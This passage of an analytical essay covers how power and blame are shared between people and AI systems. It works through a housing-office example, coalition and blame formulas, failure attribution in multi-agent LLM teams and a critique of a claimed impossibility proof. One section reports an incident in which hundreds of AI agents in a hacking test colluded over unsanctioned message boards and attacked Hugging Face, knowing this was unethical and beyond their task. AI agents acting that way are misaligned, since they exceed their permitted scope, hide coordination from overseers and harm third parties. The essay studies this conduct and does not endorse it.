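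*Gradual paths to collective flourishing* states the thesis in terms of coalitions, arguing that each handover makes sense locally and that no coalition with enough weight coordinates to stop it. This can happen even while people keep all the formal power. In an invented example, each of five councils can save £100,000 a year by dropping human review of its housing decisions. Each council that does so also costs every council, itself included, £30,000 a year, because the region trains fewer officers. Whatever the others do, a council is £70,000 a year better off dropping review than keeping it. But if all five drop it, each is £50,000 a year worse off than if all had kept it.

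Together, the five councils can decide whether human review survives in the region. But the coalition doesn't form, because every member does better by leaving it. A count of decisive coalitions would miss this, because it includes any group that could settle the matter if its members agreed, whether or not they will.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) already described a collective loss of power to AI, but argued that ceding decisions is not inevitable, because it results from collective human choices. For example, the five councils could sign an agreement, or a national law could require review. A defense of the thesis must explain why such measures will fail or come too late.

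The other objection, raised in *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, is that goodness may not be a competitive handicap. If officers caught enough mistakes to save each council £110,000 a year in court costs, councils would keep them out of self-interest. For the argument to apply across society, AI would have to outperform people so widely that keeping them almost never pays. Some forecasters expect such a world, in which a human is never the best candidate for a job, according to CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The coalition model cannot confirm this prediction, which is about future technology and costs.

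### Rules that keep people decisive

Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as elections, the military and critical infrastructure. Suppose every decision in the five-seat committee needs three votes, at least two of them from people. The AI pair is then critical only in the three coalitions where exactly two people join it. Each person is also critical in three coalitions, so the pair's share of the power falls from a half to a quarter.

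The rule occasionally leads to deadlock. When one person and both AI seats oppose the other two people, neither side can decide, so the rule needs a default, such as sending the case to the council. The floor also doesn't prevent an AI system from controlling the agenda, since two people can approve an option that the system chose for them.

In *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026), whether a person intervenes depends on how much they disagree with an AI system. Each assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and a divergence score measures how far these probabilities differ, from 0 when they are the same to 1 when they have nothing in common. Two thresholds divide the scores into agreement, disagreement and a zone in between, where the probability that the person acts equals the score.

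Suppose an officer would grant an application with probability 0.9, and the AI system would grant it with probability 0.1. The score is 0.53. If this falls in the middle zone, the AI system acts in 47% of such cases, even though the two would usually decide differently. If the officer gradually learns to decide as the system does, the score falls and the officer acts less often, so the officers who most need to practise their own judgment get the least practice.

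In Moon and Boudreaux's model, AI systems are members of the group or control its agenda. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that takes people's preferences as inputs and returns a collective choice. Researchers can then test the system against the same kinds of conditions that they apply to voting rules.

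We could ask whether the housing office's language model respects unanimity. Suppose the officers, the applicants and the council all want drafts to flag uncertain income figures, but the supplier does not. If the drafts leave out the warning, the supplier has a veto. If the supplier can change the drafts whatever everybody else wants, it is a decisive coalition of one, and it keeps that power when the five-seat committee uses the model.

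Bachmann and colleagues identify decisions throughout development that could be made collectively, including whether to build a system, which data to collect, how to label the data and what to train for. They draw on existing theory for making these decisions, such as methods for electing several winners at once. They do not propose specific institutions or test any with real stakeholders, and they acknowledge that somebody has to decide how much weight each group gets. They think this decision should also be democratic, which raises the question of who votes on the weights.

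The inputs to a collective decision can also be corrupt. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate a society's combined values to bias the AI systems that follow them. A video feed that changes what its viewers want could do this without breaking any voting rule, and the system would respond faithfully to preferences the feed had helped create.

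### What data an agency audit would need

RAND is developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model affects human decision-making. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI system handles. To compute decisive coalitions and detect agenda control, an auditor of the housing committee would need further records:

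| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Voting rules, and who can change them | Which coalitions are decisive on paper |
| Every vote, with the model and supplier behind each AI seat | Which members vote as a bloc |
| Officers' verdicts before and after they see the AI output | Whether officers agree with the AI or follow it |
| All options considered, with their order and the reasons for dropping any | Who controls the agenda |
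| Overrides, time per decision and range of tasks, over several years | Whether people's role is shrinking |
| Speed and accuracy during periods without AI | Whether people could take the work back |

Tsipursky's *A Democracy That Uses AI Agents Needs Permission Receipts* proposes that institutions write a "permission receipt" before they deploy an AI agent. The receipt would list what the agent can read and change, whom it can contact, and which actions need a named person's approval. This could help show which coalitions can decide, but it covers only formal authority. An officer who approves everything within seconds would still meet the approval requirement.

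Override rates are easy to collect, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how often the drafts are wrong. If officers reject 3% of drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the officers may have stopped reading them. If 20% of drafts contain errors, officers who reject 3% of drafts catch at most 15% of the faulty ones. An auditor could estimate the error rate by having independent staff review a random sample of files.

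To test for agenda control, the auditor could shuffle the order of the options in a random half of meetings and, in some meetings, restore an option that the AI system had dropped. If the restored options often win, the system has had more influence over decisions than its lack of a vote suggests.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess reversibility, meaning whether they could restore human decision-making. The housing office could test this most directly by switching off its AI systems for a week each year and comparing the backlog and error rate with those from the previous shutdown. Increases from one shutdown to the next would show that the officers are losing the ability to take over, even if they still held all their votes.

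## How responsibility for a joint outcome is divided

Voting records can show who had the power to refuse Ms Duran, but not who is responsible for the refusal. Lawyers often start with the but-for test, which an act passes if the outcome would not have happened without it. If either Adler or Banerjee had voted for Ms Duran, she would have won two to one, so both votes pass the test.

Suppose Cole had also followed the faulty draft, making the vote unanimous for refusal. Changing any one vote would still leave a majority for refusal, so by the but-for test no officer caused the refusal, even though all three voted for it. The test fails in this way whenever causes are redundant.

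### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern allow a vote to be a cause of the result even if switching it alone would not change the result. Roughly, a vote is a cause if there is some way of changing other votes that would make it critical, so that switching it would then change the result. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that must change. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is critical, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the candidate's six voters has degree 1 and the five opponents have degree 0.

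If all the officers in the housing office had voted to refuse, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In the actual vote, Adler and Banerjee each have degree 1 and Cole has degree 0. The draft also has degree 1, because Adler and Banerjee followed it.

Degrees of responsibility therefore add up to different totals, 6 after a 6–5 vote and 11/6 after an 11–0 vote, so they are not shares of a whole. This fits the common view that having an accomplice doesn't halve a person's guilt, but it leaves a court with no way to divide compensation among those responsible.

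The measure also depends on how much detail the model includes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. If the model includes only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also represents whose rock hit, Billy's throw is no longer a cause, and Suzy's degree rises to 1. Her degree falls back to 1/2 if the modeller excludes the unlikely case in which Billy's accurate throw would have missed.

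Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can also use the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. If no component has a high degree of responsibility for the system's success, the system can survive the loss of any one component. By the same calculation, adding officers to an office as a safeguard lowers each officer's degree of responsibility for a unanimous mistake.

### What people believed and what acting otherwise would have cost

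An agent's degree of responsibility depends on the actual facts, which the agent may not have known when it acted. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the agent's expected degree of responsibility, given its beliefs before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10 if all ten rifles seemed equally likely to hold the bullet.

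Blame may be better judged by what an agent should have known than by what it believed. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effect is not to blame for it, given what the doctor believed, but a court may ask what the doctor should have known.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the cost of acting differently. They compare the action taken, a, with an alternative, a′:

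Blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the agent thought the bad outcome was under a than under a′, or zero if it was no more likely. The function c gives the expected cost of each action, and the larger N is, the less cost excuses the agent. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative a′. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. If Bob was certain that Tom would die without his help and live with it, then δ = 1, but the cost of saving Tom can bring Bob's blameworthiness close to zero.

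The earlier equations can be applied to the housing office's eligible applicants whose cases come up late. If Adler stayed on to open every file, the office's rate of wrongful refusals would fall from 20.2% to 17.0%, so δ is 0.032. If the extra hours cost half of N, Adler's blameworthiness is 0.016. If all three officers opened every file, the rate would fall to 6.6%, a difference of 0.136. This is more than the sum of the three officers' separate effects, so judging them one at a time misses part of what they could have done together.

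*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a hundred fishermen who share a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that restraint is pointless, and overfishes too, so the fish die out. Each fisherman's δ, the amount by which he believed his own overfishing would raise the probability of this outcome, is close to zero. The formula for individual blameworthiness therefore gives each of them almost no blame.

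One way to assign blame to a group is to ask what it could have achieved by coordinating, and how difficult that would have been. If a group of fishermen depletes a shared stock but has no common language, coordination is so difficult that the group has little blame. The group has much more blame if its members could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished.

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) uses a stricter condition, that a coalition is to blame only if it could have prevented the outcome, knew that it could, and knew how. Three officers who never thought of dividing the late files among themselves would not be to blame under this condition. They could still be to blame under Friedenberg and Halpern's definition if we judge them by the beliefs that reasonable officers would have had.

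### Sharing a joint effect

Friedenberg and Halpern divide a group's blame among its members with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Imagine that the members join the group one at a time, and record how much each adds to the total on arrival. A member's Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order of arrival. In symbols, for member j of a group of n:

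Share of j = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without j)]

The sum runs over every subgroup S that includes j, |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is the blame of that subgroup. It is the only rule that meets three conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole group's total.
- **Symmetry:** renaming the members changes nothing.
- **Strong monotonicity:** a member whose contribution to every subgroup is at least as large in one situation as in another gets at least as large a share there.

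Suppose four parties could have reduced wrongful refusals in late cases. The developer could have corrected the language model's drafts. The operator of the recommender could have stopped putting slow cases last, or the manager could have reserved time for late files. Either of these two remedies would have made the other unnecessary. Adler could have opened the files after hours, which would have helped only if nobody else had acted. The table gives the effects on wrongful refusals in percentage points, and its costs are made up.

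| Party | Reduction if it acts alone | Share of the effect | Cost as a fraction of N | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 17.4 | 8.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Operator | 13.6 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Manager | 13.6 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Adler | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All four | 17.4 | 17.4 | | 12.2 |

The effect is divided into layers, and the parties who could have prevented a layer share it equally. Any one of the four could have prevented the first 3.2 points. Any one of the developer, operator and manager could have prevented the next 10.4, and only the developer could have prevented the last 3.8. If the but-for test were applied to what each party's remedy adds after everyone else has acted, it would excuse both the operator and the manager, because neither remedy would add anything.

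The ranking of blame also depends on cost. The developer has the most effective remedy, but if correcting the drafts is very expensive, most of the blame shifts to the two parties who could have helped at little expense.

The result also depends on who is on the list. Adding Banerjee and Cole raises the officers' combined share of the effect from 0.8 to 3.1 points, because they can achieve more together.

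A member's blame also depends on her beliefs. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone wants passed, but five members vote no for private reasons. One of the five believes that members could have put social pressure on one another. Given this belief, the group's blame is 0.390 and her share is 0.073, or 0.120 if changing her own vote would have been easier. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still gets 0.022, because she could have pressured the others. By this reasoning, Cole bears some blame despite voting for Ms Duran.

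Each member's figure uses that member's own beliefs, so the figures do not add up to a single total. In a real dispute, somebody would have to choose one set of beliefs and costs for everyone.

Friedenberg and Halpern also discuss an objection to dividing blame at all. The philosopher David Cooper compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient accounts for a fixed part of it. If he is right, some blame belongs to the group alone, and the efficiency condition fails.

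### Responsibility voids and gaps

A responsibility void is an outcome of joint action for which no individual meets the conditions of responsibility. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use three conditions: the person must be capable of acting autonomously, have contributed causally to the outcome, and have had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. An action contributes if it is a necessary part of some set of actions that is sufficient for the outcome.

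Under these conditions, redundant votes alone do not create a responsibility void. When all three officers vote to refuse Ms Duran, any two votes are sufficient for refusal and both votes in that pair are necessary, so each officer contributes. Each could also have avoided contributing by voting to grant, even though the other two would still have refused her.

A responsibility void can arise when everyone has a good excuse. Suppose Adler and Banerjee had no time to open the file and no reason to doubt the draft. Suppose also that the developer had tested the model carefully, the recommender's operator didn't know that late cases got less attention, and the council had turned down the manager's request for more staff. If all these excuses hold, nobody is responsible for a serious wrong. In practice, some of them would probably fail. For example, the operator could have asked how the office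 used the ranking.

We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that this reason fails for a machine that keeps learning in use, because its behaviour can change in ways that neither the maker nor the operator could foresee. The housing office's recommender is a modest example, since nobody chose the rule it learned from the officers' records.

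One reply is that there is no responsibility gap, because whoever chose to use an unpredictable machine is responsible for taking that risk. This reply works well for an operator that retrains a system every month and never checks the result. But being responsible for taking a risk is different from being responsible for what happened to Ms Duran. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues more generally that our existing practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover such cases.

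Others accept that responsibility gaps may exist but doubt that they matter. Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, asks what would be bad about them. If a fund compensated Ms Duran and the office corrected the fault, it is unclear what blaming somebody would add. This reply depends on the compensation and correction actually happening, and an office that owes nobody an explanation may have little reason to correct its faults.

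Pettit argues that a void can also be filled by holding the group itself responsible. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) he argues that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and assess the options, and controls which one it takes. He thinks an organised group can meet all three conditions. If we blamed only individuals, people could organise themselves so that their group did harm while no member was seriously at fault. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987. An official inquiry found the company extremely careless, but the courts did not hold any individual responsible to a matching degree.

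The housing office qualifies as responsible more easily if it rewrites its procedures when courts overturn its refusals than if nobody there reads the rulings. Pettit also thinks that treating a group as responsible can encourage it to develop the abilities that responsibility requires. That would be a reason to start holding even an office that ignores the rulings responsible.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied accidents in automated systems, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447. She found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operators, even when they had limited control over the system. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, but the operators protect the technology rather than the people. Her cases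 show that this happens, though not how often. Adler is an obvious candidate for such blame because Adler's name is on Ms Duran's file, despite having the smallest share in the table.

### Tracing failures in teams of language models

Developers face a practical version of the problem when a team of language models fails at a task and they need to know which agent to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a dataset of failed runs from 127 such teams. Its labels identify the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. The best automated method found the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the right step only 14.2%.

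The labels rest on a version of the but-for test. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the label goes to the earliest. In Ms Duran's case, it would go to the draft rather than the votes of Adler and Banerjee, because the draft came first. If failures are redundant, no single correction would make the run succeed, so the definition identifies no decisive error. The annotators did not rerun the corrected tasks, so the labels record what experts agreed would have happened.

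Liao and colleagues' method reconstructs how errors spread through a run, picks up to four possible causes, and asks a language model whether fixing each one would have made the task succeed. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) trace back from the final answer through the messages and handoffs that led to it. They also tested their method on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 much longer runs averaging 156 steps.

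| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 58 runs by a hand-designed team | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, 126 runs by automatically designed teams | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, all 184 runs | Luo and colleagues | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA | Luo and colleagues | about 52% | 22–24% |

Across all 184 Who&When runs, Liao and colleagues' method identifies the right agent 69% of the time and the right step 45% of the time, about as well as Luo and colleagues' method. But Luo and colleagues gave their method the correct answer to each task and used a newer language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. When that model reads the whole record in one go, it finds the right agent 65.8% of the time but the right step only 28.3% of the time. Better language models may therefore explain much of the progress in identifying agents since 2025,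 while organising the evidence helps more with steps. Even so, these methods identify the wrong agent in about three runs out of ten, and in nearly half of the long ones.

Researchers can label the causes of failures without relying on expert opinion by creating the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes this method in Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that then failed. Each label therefore marks an error whose effect was tested, but inserting errors can also leave clues to where they are.

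Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a simple classifier could pick out the inserted error in 95–100% of runs from the two text-based systems that record reasoning. The classifier read the reasoning at each step separately, so it could not have checked whether a claim contradicted earlier evidence. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning almost always stopped right after the error. Language models trained on that system's labels scored nearly 100%, but the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. *BLADE* (2026) removes one source of clues from its tests, the background data that reveal where an error was inserted.

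A method's score on inserted errors may be a poor guide to how well it finds natural ones. On a second dataset, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that uses only the words of the current step. Both were right on 50.3% of failures overall, but the classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors and only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. On a third dataset, the task is to identify every agent at fault. Blaming all the agents scores 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set counts, blaming all of them scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

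Some newer tests allow more than one party to be at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents 289 expert-labelled examples that include several perspectives on what went wrong. *POIROT* (2026) covers a simulated medical team whose seven components include AI agents, hardware and a human. Any combination of components can be at fault, which gives 128 possible answers. In one scenario, a parent pushes the team to give a patient more treatment sessions than the protocol allows. This scenario is closer to the housing office, where people and software contribute to the same mistake, but each component is still classed as either at fault or not, with no degrees of fault.

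### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many cooperated, and some attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research organisation METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

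METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the shared message board quickly joined in. One agent issued roughly 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and its share fell as other coordinators became more active. This suggests that even the coordinators were partly replaceable.

Nobody knows how many agents the attack needed. For illustration, suppose that all 700 contributed equally and that any 50 would have been enough. An agent becomes critical only after 650 others drop out, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/651. OpenAI, the operator, has degree 1, because the attack would not have happened without its test. The table compares these degrees with Shapley shares, treating the operator and each of the 700 agents as members.

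| Agents needed | Each agent's degree | Each agent's Shapley share | Operator's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/651 | 0.01% | 93% |
| 350 | 1/351 | 0.07% | 50% |
| 700 | 1 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

The operator's share grows with redundancy because other agents can replace any one agent, but the test could not happen without the operator's decision to run it. The number of participants matters much less. If 50 agents were enough, the operator's share would be 92% with 600 participants and 94% with 800.

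The split depends heavily on how we count the agents, though. If we treat all 700 as copies of one system and count them as a single member, the operator's share is 50% no matter how many were needed. OpenAI also built the models, so it may be responsible for part of the other half too.

The agents were in much the same position as the fishermen. METR reports that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined partly to help their peers. One agent's refusal would have changed almost nothing, so its blameworthiness is close to zero. As a group they could have refused with little effort, because they could already communicate and had agreed signals for "stop" and "veto". The formula would therefore assign the group a lot of blame, but only if such agents can be blamed. List's distinction between acting on goals and being a moral agent gives a reason to doubt that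 they can.

Even if OpenAI's causal share is large, its share of the blame may not be, because blame also depends on what it knew or should have known and on how burdensome better precautions would have been. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so an investigator would want to know when its staff found out. METR's report does not settle this. OpenAI chose the period the inquiry covered, which left out the earlier training incidents, and METR and OpenAI agreed that the inquiry would not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

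## Whether all responsibility can be assigned to individuals

If everyone involved in Ms Duran's refusal had a good excuse, no individual was responsible for it. More staff or better testing could have removed those excuses, so that responsibility void was avoidable. *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint by Haileleol Tibebu posted in April 2026 and revised in June, claims to prove that some voids are unavoidable. It argues that once software in a feedback loop with people is autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among individuals can meet four minimal conditions. Tibebu believes this is the first impossibility result in AI governance. The proof is short enough to check by hand, and several of its steps fail.

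### Human-agent collectives

Tibebu defines a human-agent collective as a set of people and AI agents in a shared environment, with an interaction graph and a structural causal model. The model has an equation for each member's action, based on what that member observes, and another for the outcome. The graph may contain loops, but the feedback has to die down so that everyone's actions settle into a single equilibrium.

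Each AI agent has four autonomy scores between 0 and 1. One compares its goals with its supervisor's, and another counts the messages it sends unprompted. The theorem uses only the other two:

- **Epistemic autonomy** is 1 − I(B_a; B_h)/H(B_a). B_a stands for the agent's beliefs, B_h for its human supervisor's beliefs, I for mutual information and H for uncertainty.
- **Executive autonomy** is the probability that the agent does something its supervisor would not approve.

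Suppose a scheduling program's belief about whether a case is complex has one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the officer's belief would remove 0.2 bits of it. The program's epistemic autonomy is then 0.8. If half of its actions fall outside what the officer would approve, its executive autonomy is 0.5. Its compound autonomy is the product, 0.4, which Tibebu interprets as the part of its behaviour that nobody else can predict.

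That interpretation assumes that the program mixes two policies, one that follows the supervisor and one that acts on private information, and it treats executive autonomy as the weight on the private policy. This can conflict with the definition above. If a program always uses its own judgment and always reaches decisions the officer would approve, its executive autonomy is 0 by the definition but 1 by the weight.

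### Four conditions and a threshold

An accountability framework gives each member a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome. Tibebu requires four things of it:

- **Attributability:** a member has a share only if its action changes the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** a member's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
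- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

Now take a feedback loop of n members that includes both people and AI agents, and let L be the lowest compound autonomy among its AI agents. The proof considers an outcome that only members of the loop can affect. By attributability, only they can have a share in it. According to the paper's main lemma, none of them can foresee it with a probability above 1 − L, so the foreseeability bound limits each share to 1 − L and the total to n(1 − L). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is out of reach if n(1 − L) < 1, or equivalently if

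L > 1 − 1/n

This threshold, the "accountability horizon" of the title, is 0.5 for a loop of two, 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten. In a larger network, n is the size of the smallest loop that includes both people and AI agents. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

Tibebu works through two examples with illustrative figures: a hospital with five physicians and three AI agents, and a trading firm with ten traders and compliance officers and eight trading agents. In the hospital, a diagnostic model informs a treatment recommender, and a physician reviews the recommendations and sends updates back to the diagnostic model. The diagnostic model's compound autonomy is 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 and the recommender's is 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, so L is 0.175.

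| Network | L | Threshold | Limit on the total of all shares | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.175 | 0.667 | 2.475 | none |
| Trading firm | 0.621 | 0.667 | 1.137 | none |
| Trading firm with more autonomous agents | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.900 | 10% |

The last row shows the effect of moving every agent's epistemic and executive autonomy a fifth of the way towards 1. Applying this change exactly gives an L between 0.690 and 0.697 and leaves 7–9% of responsibility unassigned, which is still above the threshold.

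In another example, 20 elected officials and staff use four AI systems to draft policies and summarise public comments. The officials review everything before they act, and the AI systems get no feedback during the decision. This network has no loop between people and AI, so the theorem does not apply. Tibebu goes further and claims that such networks are governable at any level of autonomy. Tibebu therefore advises organisations to keep AI agents from adapting to their human reviewers within a single decision.

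The paper also concludes that transparency and audits cannot remove the impossibility unless they reduce autonomy, but reducing autonomy need not mean restricting what a program does. An officer who reads a program's logs learns more about what it believes, which by definition lowers its epistemic autonomy, even if the program acts exactly as before.

### The same conflict without AI or feedback

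As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a critique of the proof, so the objections here come from applying the paper's own definitions. Blanchette's follow-up, which seems to be the only one, takes the theorem as proven and uses it to explain why courts struggle with criminal risk scores, algorithmic discrimination and medical AI.

The simplest objection involves one person throwing a die. If she throws a four, her throw raised the probability of a four from 0 to 1/6, so she meets the causal condition. But she could foresee a four only with probability 1/6, so her share of the responsibility cannot exceed 1/6. Nobody else was involved, so the other five sixths cannot be assigned to anyone. The conditions therefore conflict even without an AI, a second member or a loop.

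Responsibility can also go unassigned in an ordinary office. Suppose a careful officer decides cases alone, using payroll records that wrongly make 2% of eligible applicants look ineligible. The officer doesn't know which records are wrong. When an eligible applicant is turned away, the officer's share of the responsibility is at most about 2%. If no other member of the network has a share, at least about 98% is unassigned.

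The conditions imply a more general rule. Each person or program whose actions affect an outcome could foresee it with some probability, and the rule depends on the sum of these probabilities. If the sum is at least 1, each member can have a share of responsibility proportional to its own probability, and all the conditions hold as long as the required minimum share is small. If the sum is below 1, responsibility cannot be fully allocated. Loops and autonomy matter only if they change these probabilities, so the claim that networks without loops are always governable is false.

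We might also doubt the foreseeability bound. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and shoots at a stranger, who dies. The bound would limit his share of the responsibility to 1/6, but most people would hold him fully responsible. Foreseeability usually matters as a threshold. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would have seen the danger, and they do not hold someone who ignored an obvious danger less responsible just because the harm was uncertain.

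Completeness is also open to doubt. *Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) argues that an outcome has no fixed amount of responsibility to divide, and that each person's responsibility depends on their own relation to the outcome, not on how responsible others are. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility fit this view, since they need not add up to 1. A court dividing a fixed sum of compensation does need shares that add up to 1, but a theorem about dividing compensation is narrower than one about responsibility.

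### Where the proof fails

The main lemma rests on a confusion between how much a member knows and how probable the outcome is. Someone with no inside information can still foresee an outcome that was likely anyway. The lemma excludes this case on the grounds that, if an AI agent acts on private information, the other members learn too little about what it will do to assign a high probability to the outcome.

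Suppose an officer and a scheduling program form a loop of two, which makes the threshold 0.5. The program's compound autonomy is 0.9. Cases run late 95% of the time, and would run late 90% of the time if either member changed its habits. Both can foresee a delay with probability 0.95, whereas the lemma sets the limit at 0.1. Each could take half the responsibility, and all four conditions would hold even though the program's compound autonomy is well above the supposed threshold.

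The lemma also conflicts with the rules of probability. Suppose there are only two types of outcome: the market crashes or it doesn't. If only the loop's members can affect whether it crashes, only they can affect whether it doesn't, so the lemma should apply to both. A member's probabilities for the two must add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. But the lemma limits both to 1 − L, which is below 0.5 when L is above 0.5. Since the threshold is never lower than 0.5, the lemma fails for yes-or-no outcomes in every network where the theorem is supposed to apply.

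This contradiction can disappear when outcomes are divided into more types. If an investigator recorded the size of a crash to the nearest percentage point, no one would have foreseen the exact result with high probability. But the conclusion then depends on the finer division, just as it depends on the division into six faces in the case of the die.

The appendix to *The Accountability Horizon* contains a better bound, in which a member's probability is at most the outcome's base rate plus a term that grows with the member's information:

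κ ≤ P(outcome) + √(information/2)

Here κ is the probability that the member can foresee the outcome, and information is measured in nats. Even a member with no information can then foresee a common outcome at its base rate. The main text drops P(outcome), so its threshold depends on autonomy alone.

The lemma also leaves out what members can do themselves. A trader who uses a switch to shut down all trading knows that trading will stop, however unpredictable the software is, so the trader's share can be 1.

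Tibebu argues that every loop has an outcome that only its members can affect, because an outsider's action leaves the members' equations unchanged. The equations do stay the same, but the action can change their inputs. In the housing office, the officers and the recommender form a loop, and the language model supplies drafts from outside it. Correcting the drafts prevents most wrongful refusals in late cases without changing how officers respond to a draft.

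The hospital example has the same problem. Its third AI agent allocates resources and exchanges outputs with the treatment recommender. This allocator is outside the physician's loop but can influence the loop, so it could have a share in what the loop does. The paper opens with an AI system that reallocates ventilators against the physicians' triage rules, and presents the hospital as a simplified version of that case. Yet the allocator's autonomy has no effect on L, because L covers only AI agents in loops with people.

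The network also leaves out the developer and the managers who decided how much autonomy the AI agents would have. An article on AIhub warns that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from human decisions about its training, permissions and deployment. If the network included the people who made those decisions, they would affect nearly everything the loop does and could have shares of the responsibility for it.

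Under the formula, an organisation can pass just by adding a bystander. Suppose the more autonomous trading firm has only one loop, and the firm adds a clerk who only forwards messages from one member to the next. The loop now has four members, so the threshold rises from 0.667 to 0.75, and the firm passes with an L of 0.700. The clerk has a causal effect, because messages stop if the clerk does, and can therefore be assigned up to 30% of the responsibility. This resembles the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

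Finally, Tibebu claims that a fair division always exists below the threshold, which would make the threshold a sharp boundary. The proposed division gives each member a share in proportion to how well it could foresee the outcome. This works only if the members' probabilities for the outcome add up to at least 1, and the lemma gives only an upper limit on that total. In the hospital, the limit for the loop is 2.475, but if all eight members give a rare drug reaction a 1% chance, the total is 0.08. Tibebu tries to close this gap with a legal test that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions. The test may help identify causes, but it doesn't imply that the probabilities reach any particular total.

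### What the simulated networks check

Tibebu reports that the predictions held in all 3,000 synthetic networks. Each network has five people and five AI agents, with random autonomy scores and a random interaction graph. For each network, the simulation calculates L, the threshold 1 − 1/n, and the deficit 1 − n(1 − L). The deficit is set to zero if it is negative or if there is no loop between people and AI.

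The deficit is positive exactly when L is above the threshold, because the two statements are the same inequality rearranged, so the simulation could have produced a violation only if the code had a bug. A real test of the lemma would simulate outcomes, calculate how well each member could foresee them, and compare the results with 1 − L. Tibebu acknowledges that the experiments check only internal consistency, and that testing the model empirically would require autonomy estimates from deployed systems.

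The random graphs also rarely contain the sealed loops that the proof requires. If each possible arrow is present with probability 0.5, the chance that no arrows lead into a given two-member loop from the other eight members is 1 in 65,536.

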